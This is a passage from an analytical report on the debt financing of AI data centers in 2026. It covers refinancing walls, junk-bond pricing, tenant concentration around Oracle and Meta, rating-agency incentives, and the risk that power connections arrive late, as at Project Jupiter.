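Moody's also warned of a large volume of loans due in 2027–29. Most of these probably have nothing to do with data centers. EconoTimes describes them as loans "across sectors", and *穆迪：私募信贷对接AI融资，哪些风险点值得关注* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, traces the pressure to private loans made between 2020 and 2022, when borrowing was much cheaper in many regions. Moody's expected a default rate of 5.8% in the year to June 2026 among 607 companies without public ratings whose loans are held by mid-market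 collateralized loan obligations, funds that buy company loans and sell bonds against them. This rate measures trouble at medium-sized companies, so it is weak evidence about the risk of lending to a campus with a hyperscaler as its tenant.

The dates aren't firm either. In a May report on private credit, Moody's (2026) placed the "maturity wall" in 2028–2030 for loans made before interest rates rose.

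The wall could still hurt data centers, because funds and insurers would have to refinance older companies while developers were asking them to replace construction loans. Some data-center debt will also fall due in the same period. A two-year mortgage loan of the kind O'Hara described, made in 2025 with three one-year extensions, first comes due in 2027 and could run until 2030.

Much data-center debt also doesn't fit the claim that the first lease repays everything. GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* points out that asset-backed deals typically have an expected repayment date after five or seven years and aren't designed to pay down the debt before then. If the owner can't refinance on that date, investors depend on the buildings staying attractive to tenants for much longer. Hu, of Moody's, described these securities as repaying some debt along the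 way, so practice seems to vary. Octus reported that a high-yield bond of about $715 million from the data-center company Yondr has no scheduled repayment before maturity. The lenders' argument is therefore much stronger for the Michigan notes than for data-center debt in general.

### What buyers charged in 2026

Carrier Management (2026) reported that AI companies and projects raised at least $200 billion of debt in 2025, and probably much more, because many deals are private. By the end of October 2026, EconoTimes had reported $489 billion for that year.

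High-yield bonds grew even faster. White & Case put American high-yield issuance for AI infrastructure at $26.6 billion for January to April, more than double the total for all of 2025. MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds. Here’s Why* (2026), which summarizes a Forbes article, reports that developers and AI cloud companies had sold $37 billion of high-yield bonds for American data centers by mid-October, nearly half of all data-center bonds that year. If the two counts are comparable, sales slowed from nearly $7 billion a month before May to about $2 billion a month afterward.

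In October 2025, WULF Compute paid 7.75% when companies with similar ratings paid an average of 5.5%. A month later, the developer Applied Digital sold bonds with a 9.25% coupon. At that rate, the example project would pay $138 million a year instead of $121 million. By June 2026, Applied Digital could borrow $1.59 billion at 7% for a data center that CoreWeave would use (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

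CoreWeave's bonds led the sell-off in October. Bonds it issued in June at a yield of 9.675% were yielding about 15% by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The average yield on all speculative-grade debt was 8.41%, an 18-month high, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default also rose, and MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reported that a fund tracking American high-yield bonds was down for the year.

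Volta, a cloud company, was looking to borrow $5 billion that same week. It had been in business for about a week in early August when Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion computing contract with it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*. JPMorgan was sounding out lenders by the end of that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*, reported that Volta leases its first site, a hydroelectric-powered campus in Norway, from a bitcoin miner. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, reported that the debt came with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision, which they took as evidence that lenders were nervous.

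Anthropic's six-year contract would bring Volta an average of $1.67 billion a year. Repaying $5 billion in equal installments over the same period, at an assumed 10% interest rate, would take about $1.15 billion a year. Because Volta is selling computing, it has to pay for electricity, rent and staff out of the difference, so its margin is smaller than these figures suggest. The contract is also less than half as long as the leases that Blue Owl and Blackstone describe.

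TeraWulf, WULF Compute's parent, was preparing a bond sale of about the same size in December, also for a project with Anthropic as the customer. Faisal (2026) reported in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale* that Anthropic had signed 20-year leases worth about $19 billion on a 401 MW campus in Kentucky, and that Google would back the rent until Anthropic earned an investment-grade rating. The promised payments are nearly four times the planned debt, compared with twice for Volta. The bonds would still be high yield, and the campus won't be finished until 2028.

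### Fear of default or too many bonds?

Investors demand a higher yield when they think a borrower is more likely to default, or when they already own plenty of similar debt. The distinction matters to the lenders' case because a long lease can protect a project from investors' reluctance to buy more, but it protects against default only to the extent that the tenant can be relied on to pay the rent.

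Bonds from the largest technology companies are the clearest case of too much supply. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Oracle sold more than $300 billion of them between the start of 2025 and July 2026, including nearly $80 billion in currencies other than the dollar. Advisor Perspectives (2026) attributed the rise in their borrowing costs relative to safer debt to "technicals", meaning supply and demand. Alphabet is rated Aa2, so there is little reason to fear that it will default. John Fekete of the credit manager Crescent Capital told Creditflux that the market could absorb more bonds from hyperscalers, though buyers would probably want a somewhat lower price.

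QTS, Blackstone's data-center operator, also seems to have run into a crowded market. In November it cut a planned $800 million debt sale to about $300 million. According to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg's reporting, some investors wanted a higher yield, and others had limited room for more QTS debt because the company had already borrowed from the same market several times. Blackstone preferred to borrow less rather than pay more, a choice that a borrower in distress might not have had.

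CoreWeave's 15% yield, about 6.6 percentage points above the average for speculative-grade bonds, is harder to explain without fear of default. If investors expected to recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption, that gap would compensate them for an extra 11% chance of default each year (6.6 ÷ 0.6). Investors' actual estimate was probably lower, since part of the gap may reflect the supply of bonds or the difficulty of selling them in a falling market.

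But in late November, banks were marketing a $4.3 billion loan tied to CoreWeave's contract with Meta at 3.25 points above a benchmark rate, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). The loan is also backed by chips, and the final rate may differ. Even so, the offer is good market evidence for the lenders' view, because Meta's commitment appears to have made a risky borrower much cheaper to finance.

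Even with a tenant as strong as Meta, CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions to finance the data center it is developing, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta's credit doesn't ensure that a lower-rated developer will finish the building, so investors may have wanted compensation for construction risk as well as for the number of similar bonds on sale.

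EconoTimes' *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027* (2026) reported S&P's view that the extra yield on risky debt in the wider credit market was still unusually small in December, but that weaker borrowers could be the first to pay more and lose access to the market.

More weak borrowers will need that access. In May, Octus analysts Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026) estimated that the seven largest AI infrastructure companies without investment-grade ratings might have to raise over $400 billion in four years to reach their capacity targets. That borrowing wouldn't matter much to lenders whose debt is repaid from rent on the first lease. But an asset-backed deal that has to be refinanced in 2030 could default because investors already hold as many data-center bonds as they want, even if its tenants are still paying rent.

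## The critics' view: ratings understate the shared risk

The lenders' case rests on assessing each building, lease and loan separately. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, summarizes the objection as "Different deals, same customer." Even if every loan deserves its rating, an investor who holds twenty of them may be in more danger than the ratings indicate.

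### One tenant behind many loans

Oracle's rent supports at least four large financings. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), an alert from a litigation firm, lists $10 billion of debt on a site in Abilene, Texas, $38 billion on two sites in Texas and Wisconsin, and $18 billion on one in New Mexico. The Michigan notes bring the total to $80 billion. A lender with a piece of each would have loans in four states but still depend on Oracle. The $38 billion and $18 billion loans run for four years, so that $56 billion will probably need refinancing around 2029.

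Oracle in turn relies on OpenAI, which has agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle, $38 billion from Amazon and $22 billion from CoreWeave. Loans to an Oracle campus and to CoreWeave appear to depend on different companies, but both are safer if OpenAI keeps growing. Some junk-rated borrowers similarly depend on Google, which backs the rent at WULF Compute, Meridian and TeraWulf's planned campus in Kentucky. Google's credit is strong, so this concentration isn't much of a danger today.

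Suppliers are involved too. The chipmaker Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has committed up to $100 billion to OpenAI. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Nvidia also signed a $6.3 billion deal in September 2025 to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity through early 2032. The agreement makes CoreWeave a safer borrower, but if demand for AI fell, Nvidia would be paying for idle computers while selling fewer new chips.

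Sharing a tenant raises the chance of a very large loss, even when the average loss and the rating on each loan stay the same. Suppose an investor holds ten loans, each with a 5% chance of default before it is repaid. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance that three or more default is about 1.2%. If all ten loans depend on one tenant and default only when it does, that chance rises to 5%, and all ten default together.

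A rating on a single loan leaves out shared risk by design, and investors are responsible for managing that risk. The rating agency has to account for it when someone pools the loans and sells slices of the pool, because the rating on each slice depends on how likely the loans are to fail together. Quinn Emanuel reports that lenders have begun pooling data-center loans and selling the slices to asset managers and pension funds.

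### Where the $10.3 trillion comes from

Van Nieuwerburgh made a fuller version of the argument in the September 2026 draft of his paper for the Brookings Institution, an American research organization. He starts with the 200 MW campus on which the example project is based. Its computers receive enough power for roughly 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at 142 kilowatts per rack. At about $4 million each, the racks account for $4.7 billion of the $5.6 billion equipment cost. The whole campus costs $8.2 billion, and five such campuses make a gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW), so the cost per gigawatt is $41 billion.

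He estimates that the United States will complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion covers work done by 2032 on the later projects and, presumably, rising costs. 许's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese summary of the Brookings podcast interview *The $10 trillion question*, gives the cost increase as 4% a year. Spending would average 3.63% of American GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

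The most doubtful assumption is that developers will finish what they have announced. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put existing American capacity at about 50 GW, with 36 GW under construction, and warned that shortages of chips and other parts might prevent tens of gigawatts from being built. The estimate also seems to apply the cost of an AI training campus to all the new capacity, although some sites will probably do ordinary cloud work on cheaper machines. Economic growth matters less, since even 4% a year after inflation would lower the share of GDP only to about 3%.

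The March draft multiplied 200 GW by the same cost to get $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP. The total therefore rose by a quarter in six months, even though the capacity due by 2032 fell slightly.

No discussant's reply to the paper has turned up, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had published a much lower estimate in January. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected American data-center spending to reach 0.8% to 1.3% of GDP within five years and did not think the boom especially large by historical standards. Their forecast already looks too low, because the five hyperscalers' capital spending is on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, roughly 2.5% of American GDP, though they spend some of it abroad and on things other than data centers. Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion is better read as what the industry's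 plans would cost than as a forecast.

His argument about credit doesn't depend on the exact total. In 2026, the hyperscalers' capital spending is set to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time, so outside investors have to supply more of the money.

### How leases and joint ventures raise leverage

If the tenant of the $8.2 billion campus pays cash for the equipment and the landlord borrows 75% of the $2.6 billion cost of the building and power, debt is only 24% of the total cost. But it is 75% of the cost of the part that secures the loan. Van Nieuwerburgh gives 70% to 80% as the usual range for such assets. Industry averages don't show this leverage because they include the equipment that hyperscalers buy without borrowing.

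Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana has even more debt. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion, so debt was 90% of the total. Meta's own ratio, using the book value of its equity, was 25%. Because Meta kept only a minority stake, the loan stays off its balance sheet. Cleary Gottlieb says such structures let hyperscalers expand without hurting the measures their credit ratings depend on.

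The joint venture's bonds yielded 6.58% when it sold them, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest will total more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta will pay it through higher rent.

A 10% fall in Hyperion's value would eliminate the owners' stake. The lenders would have little cushion either, since debt service coverage is only about 1.15, according to 许, almost the same as for the Michigan notes. Their main protection is the contract with Meta, which has signed five consecutive four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049 and can leave all or part of the campus at the end of each. Leaving would trigger Meta's residual value guarantee, which Quinn Emanuel puts at up to $28 billion, slightly more than the debt.

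According to slides from Columbia Business School, Meta also bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. S&P's rating of A+, one step below Meta's own, therefore looks reasonable despite the 90% leverage. Buyers evidently agreed, since the bonds rose from 100 to 110 after the sale, though they later slipped to 106.

The guarantee is less reassuring if many tenants have to pay at once. Buildings would probably lose the most value in a slump in demand for AI computing, when the tenants' own AI income was also falling. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers own some of their data centers and might move work into those, leaving the rented ones empty. Meta could probably still honor its guarantee in such a slump, but a weaker company might not be able to.

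Van Nieuwerburgh also found signs of shared risk in share prices. Beta measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The beta of real estate investment trusts that own data centers rose from about 0.5 to about 1 in recent years, so these trusts no longer behave like defensive investments. This is only indirect evidence about loans, since share prices can fall together while every tenant keeps paying.

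According to the March draft, it was premature to conclude that the sector threatens the financial system. Van Nieuwerburgh mainly asks for better disclosure of who owes what to whom. Van Nieuwerburgh and Su (2026) began to map these obligations in November in *Clouds of Credit*.

### Borrowing on top of borrowing

A project loan may be only one of several layers of debt. The owner of the example project put in $300 million, or 21% of the cost. If that money came from an investment fund that had borrowed half of it, only $150 million, or 11% of the cost, would be money that nobody has to repay.

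The lender may have borrowed too. Suppose a private credit fund made the $1.1 billion loan and got half the money from a bank (the shares in this example are invented). If the project defaulted and the loan lost 20% of its value, or $220 million, the fund's investors would lose 40% of their $550 million, instead of the 20% they would lose if the fund had not borrowed. Because the investors absorb losses first, the bank would lose nothing unless the loan lost more than half its value. A rating on the project's debt does not cover the fund or the bank.

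Quinn Emanuel describes a real chain of this kind. New York and Pennsylvania state pension plans have invested in a $7 billion Blue Owl fund that backs Hyperion and several Oracle sites. Up to a quarter of American bank loans to other financial companies now go to private credit firms, compared with 1% in 2013. Large life insurers have nearly $1 trillion in private credit.

Aldasoro and colleagues put private credit to AI-related companies at just over $200 billion, almost 8% of all private credit, and at only about 5% of the average fund's loans. They were more concerned about the interest rates. AI-related companies paid 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate and other borrowers paid 6.1, so lenders seemed to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers, even though share prices implied exceptionally high profits. Either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders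 were expecting too much. The comparison is weak evidence about large data-center campuses, however, because it covers many kinds of AI, big-data and cloud companies, and the average loan to them was only $169 million.

A fall in share prices could make borrowing harder even if tenants keep paying rent. *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex*, a working paper, describes a loop in which long-term contracts raise a company's value, the higher value lets it borrow more, and the borrowing pays for more data centers. If investors doubt the contracts, the loop reverses. The paper adds that some kinds of financing depend on this loop much more than others.

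### Moody's scenario of a 40% fall

Moody's analysts, led by Vincent Gusdorf, described such a reversal in a January 2026 scenario in which AI-related valuations fell 40%. The possible triggers, according to Bloomberg's account of the report on ThinkAdvisor, included weak earnings at a major AI company and growing doubt that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic would ever generate much cash. Moody's did not say that AI was in a bubble.

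Private credit would be one of the main ways losses spread. Fund managers would have to relax the terms of existing loans to prevent defaults, and would stop making new loans. Many of these funds hold assets that seldom trade, so losses could stay hidden until investors asked for their money back. Some funds might then suspend withdrawals, and the collateral could lose much of its value before withdrawals resumed. Banks rarely lend directly to AI start-ups, but they lend to private credit and private equity firms.

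Pension funds would lose money on shares, particularly funds that track an index and so hold whatever is in it. Insurers could face claims from lawsuits. Households would feel poorer and might spend less, which would also hurt companies with no connection to AI.

For data centers, the pause in new lending could matter most. An owner whose construction loan came due during the pause might be unable to refinance it, even with a good tenant.

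Moody's expected little damage to the credit of companies like Microsoft and Alphabet, which have many other sources of income and could buy struggling start-ups cheaply. If so, hyperscalers would keep paying most of their rent, and the strongest leases would work as intended. The scenario therefore supports the critics' concerns about funds, weaker tenants and refinancing more than their concerns about investment-grade leases. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article for institutional property investors, made a similar distinction. It said deals like Hyperion had given the largest hyperscalers more time before their debts came due, but urged investors to check tenant concentration and refinancing risk at weaker companies.

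### What official bodies counted in 2026

Official concern grew during the year. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues called the risks to financial stability moderate. In May, according to minutes published by the New York Fed (2026), members of an advisory panel discussed the gap between immediate spending on AI and revenue that might take a long time to arrive. They also asked whether customers would keep buying AI services at prices that covered the full cost. In October, the BIS bulletin *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) noted that companies were financing a rising share of AI infrastructure with long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

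The largest figures came in November, and they measure quite different things. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reported the Federal Reserve's estimate for the biggest American banks. Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026) reported the Bank of England's estimate for the hyperscalers. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) summarized the work of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

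| Source of estimate | Published | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS economists | January | Over $200 billion | Private credit loans to AI-related companies |
| Financial Stability Board | May | About $220 billion | Banks' credit lines to private credit, used and unused, for all industries |
| Federal Reserve | November | Close to $1 trillion | Largest American banks' exposure to technology firms, developers, SPVs, private credit and utilities involved in financing advanced computing |
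| Bank of England | November | Just over $4 trillion | Debt and off-balance-sheet promises of six hyperscalers, including SpaceX |

These figures overlap, so adding them would count some amounts twice. They also measure exposure, the amount at stake, which may be far more than anyone would lose. A trillion dollars owed mostly by companies like Microsoft would be less worrying than a much smaller sum owed by start-ups.

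Even the amount of debt is uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh put off-balance-sheet and related structures at about $1.4 trillion, with banks holding roughly half. The Federal Reserve put debt tied to advanced computing at more than $680 billion by October. Different definitions may explain the gap, but an investor judging the shared risk can't easily tell which number to use.

Official bodies were closer to the critics on the financial links between AI companies. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and the International Monetary Fund also drew attention to circular financing, in which companies along the AI supply chain fund one another. According to *Meet Your Overlords* (Roach, 2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr raised the same issue in a speech on 16 November. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, thought the stock market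 looked "bubbly" but found the danger from fragile financing much harder to assess.

### Do the agencies have a reason to be generous?

Some critics suspect that agencies overlook risk because borrowers pay them. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an opinion article, compared the current boom with the years before 2008, when agencies gave high ratings to securities backed by bad mortgages. It cited a triple-A rating on a deal from TechCore, a vehicle of the investment firm GI Partners. The deal is backed by a single redeveloped data center in Illinois. The article also repeated a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying agencies to rate Anthropic and OpenAI investment grade once the two companies went public.

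A triple-A rating on debt backed by one building is easier to defend than it sounds because it usually covers only the slice that gets paid first. Suppose the example project's $1.1 billion loan were split into two equal slices. The building would have to sell for about 61% less than its $1.4 billion cost before the sale failed to repay the senior $550 million. Interest on that slice at 7% would be $38.5 million a year, about a fifth of the rent.

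Losses on that scale have some precedent. Manzi, Georges and colleagues wrote for S&P that data-center vacancy reached 50% to 70% in places such as northern Virginia and Dallas after the dot-com boom. If the example project had many tenants and 70% of its space were empty, the remaining $54 million of rent would still cover interest on the senior slice, as long as rents didn't fall. With only one tenant, the building would be either full or empty. Whether TechCore's rating was generous therefore depends on how many tenants it has and how much junior debt would take losses first.

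The agencies' published methods do account for a dominant tenant. Moody's considers tenant quality when it sorts data centers into tiers, and KBRA has said that it could downgrade the Michigan notes if Oracle's credit weakens. This makes each rating more accurate, but it also means many ratings could fall together. If Oracle's rating fell to junk, several bonds might lose their investment-grade ratings in the same month, and insurers that can hold little junk debt might all try to sell them.

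S&P has four approaches to data-center debt, according to Quinn Emanuel, one each for corporate borrowing, project finance, asset-backed securities and commercial mortgage-backed securities. Separate approaches make sense because the contracts differ, but they also give a borrower some room to choose the structure and the agency likely to yield the best rating.

S&P has withheld triple-A ratings from data-center asset-backed securities, a decision that may lose it business. S&P and Moody's have also publicly warned about the sector. Manzi and colleagues described rising leverage, unsustainable valuations and more aggressive financing as typical ingredients of a bust. They thought many leases might expire together in about ten years, and expected remote data centers to have few alternative uses, which would reduce what lenders could recover. But their article carries a notice that it does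 not comment on ratings, and a warning of this kind loses an agency much less business than refusing a client the rating it wants.

Moody's has a conflict of interest, which it discloses. Reported lobbying by banks is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that any agency gave in. The TechCore example doesn't show that a fee influenced the rating either. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects lawsuits over credit ratings like those that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and it would gain business from them. But the early cases it describes accuse Oracle and CoreWeave of misleading investors and do not target the rating agencies.

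## Whether power arrives in time

A long lease to a strong tenant protects lenders once the rent starts. But many tenants pay nothing until the building has electricity, and by then the construction lenders have usually paid out the full loan. Power delays are therefore mainly a risk to developers and construction lenders. Owners of data centers that already have power may gain from a power shortage.

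### How a late connection becomes a loss

A developer applies to the local utility for a connection, and engineers study whether the grid can carry the extra load. If it can't, someone has to build a new line, substation or power plant, often with permission from state regulators and landowners. The data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so it can easily be ready before the grid connection is.

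Suppose this happens to the example project. The owner has drawn the whole $1.1 billion loan, so interest accrues at $6.4 million a month, and the tenant isn't yet paying its $15 million of monthly rent. The owner would have paid the interest out of the rent, so adding the two figures together would overstate the damage. The owner needs $6.4 million a month from its reserves or its investors, unless the lenders agree to add the interest to the loan. The missing rent is merely postponed if the 15-year lease begins when the power arrives, but it is lost if the lease ends on a fixed date.

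The table assumes that the lenders are patient. They add the unpaid interest to the loan, and the owner then repays it over 15 years of rent. The last column applies the same delays to a project with debt service coverage of only 1.14, the figure KBRA expects for the Michigan notes. (Unlike the Michigan campus, this project has no fixed rent dates.)

| Length of delay | Interest added to the example loan | Rent postponed or lost | Coverage, example project | Coverage, project that started at 1.14 |
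|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 1.49 | 1.14 |
| 6 months | $39 million | $90 million | 1.44 | 1.10 |
| 12 months | $77 million | $180 million | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| 24 months | $159 million | $360 million | 1.30 | Just under 1 |

The example project could survive a two-year delay, but rent at the project with the thinner cushion would no longer cover its debt payments.

Penalties make a delay more expensive. Under a hypothetical lease that gave the tenant a day of free rent for every day the building was late, a six-month delay would leave the owner without income for a year. The owner would permanently lose $90 million of rent and owe $77 million of interest before the first rent payment arrived.

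Lenders lose the most if the tenant can cancel after a final deadline. After a year's delay, the lenders in the example would be owed about $1.18 billion, or 84% of the cost of the building. They would lose money if the building sold for less than that, and a data center with no tenant and no power would probably sell for much less.

A developer that learns early that power will be late can slow construction and leave part of the loan undrawn. The same delay costs far more if the developer learns about it when the building is nearly finished.

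### Why tenants agree to share the risk

In its January 2026 outlook, Moody's called access to electricity a key constraint on new data centers in most markets. It welcomed some tenants' willingness to count a data center as complete even if power isn't available, because this helps offset the risk of building so fast.

With such a waiver, the example's tenant would start paying $15 million a month for a building it couldn't use, which would comfortably cover the monthly loan payment of about $10 million. The construction lender would be much safer, and the tenant would bear the risk of the utility delivering power late.

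The tenant's other costs help explain why it might accept this apparently bad bargain. The computers in the example cost $2.8 billion. If the tenant replaces them every four years, they lose about $58 million of value a month, nearly four times the rent. A tenant that expects to earn money from those machines may be quite willing to risk some rent if the waiver keeps the developer and its contractors working quickly. It would be less willing if it had plenty of other space.

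A waiver covers only the risks that the contract names. If the developer finishes the building itself late, or if the lease lets the tenant postpone rent after an unexpected event, the lender may still have to wait.

### Minimum bills and private power plants

Utilities face the opposite risk, that a data center may never open or may use less electricity than its owner promised after a utility has built a line or a power plant for it. Other customers could then end up paying for the unused equipment. In its report of 8 May 2025, Moody's addressed the steps that American utilities were taking to limit this risk. In October 2025 it judged that the return provisions agreed by the utility NiSource reduced the risk of building power plants outside its ordinary regulated business to serve data centers.

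The Ohio settlement that Moody's praised in July 2025 is a minimum-payment tariff. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, the example project would spend about $61 million a year on electricity if it always ran at full power. Under Ohio's 85% minimum, it would still owe $52 million a year if every computer were switched off.

A tariff that makes the utility's debt safer can make the data center's debt riskier if the landlord signed the electricity contract. In the example, the tenant pays for electricity. If the landlord had signed instead and the tenant left, the landlord would owe $52 million a year to the utility and $121 million to its lenders, with no rent coming in.

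State governments are moving more of these costs to data centers. On 18 August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order requiring developers to supply and pay for their own power. *Data Centers Getting Easier to Finance, Harder to Build* (Hunter, 2026) also cited a Politico report that eight states had cut back their tax subsidies for data centers. In May, S&P Global (2026) described such measures as a sign that policymakers wanted operators to take on costs and risks that the public used to bear.

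A data center with its own power plant can avoid much of the wait for the grid. The energy-data company Currence tracks 777 announced projects of more than 50 MW each. Those that plan to use on-site power, either alone or with grid power, make up less than 10% of the projects but nearly half of the capacity, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. If the same projects account for the roughly 190 GW that Currence says developers have announced since 2024, these sites would average more than 1 GW each. Developers of the largest campuses are evidently the least able to wait for a utility.

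On-site power protects the utility's other customers from overbuilding, but it leaves the data center's owner or tenant with the cost of the plant, the fuel and any breakdowns. Some developers use it only until the grid connection is ready, so they may pay for two power supplies. The plant needs permits and fuel, so it can be late too.

### Project Jupiter: a late pipeline and an $18 billion loan

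Project Jupiter is a 2.45 GW campus under construction in southern New Mexico. Blue Owl's Stack Infrastructure is developing it, and Oracle is the tenant and will use it to host computing for OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (November 2025) reported that about 20 banks were providing the construction loan and would then sell the debt to others.

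The campus is due to run on on-site fuel cells that turn natural gas into electricity, so it needs a pipeline more than a grid connection. The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, twice refused to let the pipeline cross state land, citing water use and emissions (Stan, 2026, *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year*). The fuel cells also need an air-quality permit. The New Mexico Supreme Court stopped the permit process and later restarted it (Davis, 2026, *Project Jupiter air quality permit process paused*; KSFR, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges*).

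| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Banks provide about $18 billion |
| March 2026 | The land commissioner refuses the pipeline's route |
| 15 July 2026 | The commissioner refuses it again |
| 14 August 2026 | The pipeline company moves its opening from the next day to 1 February 2027 |
| 23 August 2026 | The state supreme court halts the air-permit process |
| 17 September 2026 | The court rejects two legal challenges and lets the process resume |
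| 24 September 2026 | Oracle's force majeure notice becomes public |
| 2028 | Planned opening of the campus |
| About November 2029 | The four-year loan falls due |

A force majeure clause excuses a party from an obligation because of events outside its control. Oracle used one to protect itself if the Jupiter data center fails to open in 2028, but did not try to leave the project. *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, cites an unnamed source who said Oracle is responsible for securing the power, cannot terminate the lease under any circumstances, and pays the cost of the debt.

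According to the same source, Blue Owl has about $3 billion of equity in the project and earns 9% a year on it during development, which should rise to about 11% after completion. Oracle's notice extends the period of lower payments, so each year of delay would cost Blue Owl about $60 million (2% of $3 billion). Blue Owl would still receive the higher rent for as many years as planned, but starting later.

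If this account is right, the contract is working as lenders argue it should. Late power has cost the landlord fairly little and the banks nothing, because Oracle keeps paying. But even though Oracle was responsible for the power, it found a way to postpone part of its rent when the power was in doubt. Lenders to other projects should check whether the tenant can do the same, particularly with the payments that cover the debt.

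Oracle and Blue Owl both played down the notice. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) quoted Oracle as saying that Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule" and Blue Owl as saying that the financial commitments had not changed. Investors seemed less confident. *Oracle Declares Force Majeure on $165 Billion Project Jupiter Data Center* (Duprey, 2026) reported that Jupiter's debt was already trading below its face value that day. The low price may have reflected worry about Oracle's own credit rather than about a power delay.

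Refinancing is a bigger danger to the banks than a few months without full rent. If Jupiter opens in mid-2028, it will have operated for more than a year when the loan falls due. If it opens 18 months late, Blue Owl will have to refinance an unfinished campus or ask the banks for more time.

Oracle may be able to solve the problem by paying more for gas. In October, Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) summarized a Bloomberg report that Oracle might truck in gas at about four times the cost of pipeline gas. Oracle has done this for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. The pipeline would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day. At an assumed pipeline price of $3 per thousand cubic feet, trucking that amount would cost an extra $3.6 million a day, or $1.3 billion a year. The first building to open would need much less,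 so trucks make more sense as a temporary supply than as a replacement for the pipeline.

Trucks would not solve the problem with Project Jupiter's air quality permit. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) reports that at the end of October, neither the state's environment department nor the hearing officer would make an official decision on the permit's unrealistic timeline.

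Oracle has a similar problem with the grid in Wisconsin. Its $15 billion campus in Port Washington appears to be the Wisconsin site covered by the $38 billion of debt that Quinn Emanuel described. *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over* (Tomich, 2026) reported that state regulators withdrew their finding on 6 August 2026 that the application for a $1.4 billion power line was complete. The six-month application process had to begin again. *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center* (Kiefer, 2026) reported that the transmission company had filed a revised application by mid-September. A decision is therefore unlikely before about March 2027, and the company would still have to build the line.

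*Oracle's Wisconsin Data Center Unmasked* (Raman, 2026), an article sharply critical of Oracle, emphasizes the financial guarantees that regulators demanded so that other customers would not have to pay for the new equipment if Oracle left. The demand led to a lawsuit. Such guarantees use up credit or cash that could have supported the project's debt.

### How much capacity is late

Data centers will almost certainly use much more electricity, according to official forecasts, but the forecasts are less useful for judging whether it will arrive on time. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body whose figures Moody's uses, projects that data centers worldwide will consume about 600 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from about 525 in 2025. It expects the United States to lead the growth in capacity through 2030.

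Requests to connect to the grid are a much worse guide to demand. In September, the Texas grid operator ERCOT had requests for about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand. That is also about seven times the average power all the world's data centers are likely to use this year, which is about 68 GW based on the international forecast of 600 terawatt-hours. Developers will never build most of the projects behind these requests, and some are probably applying in several places for one project.

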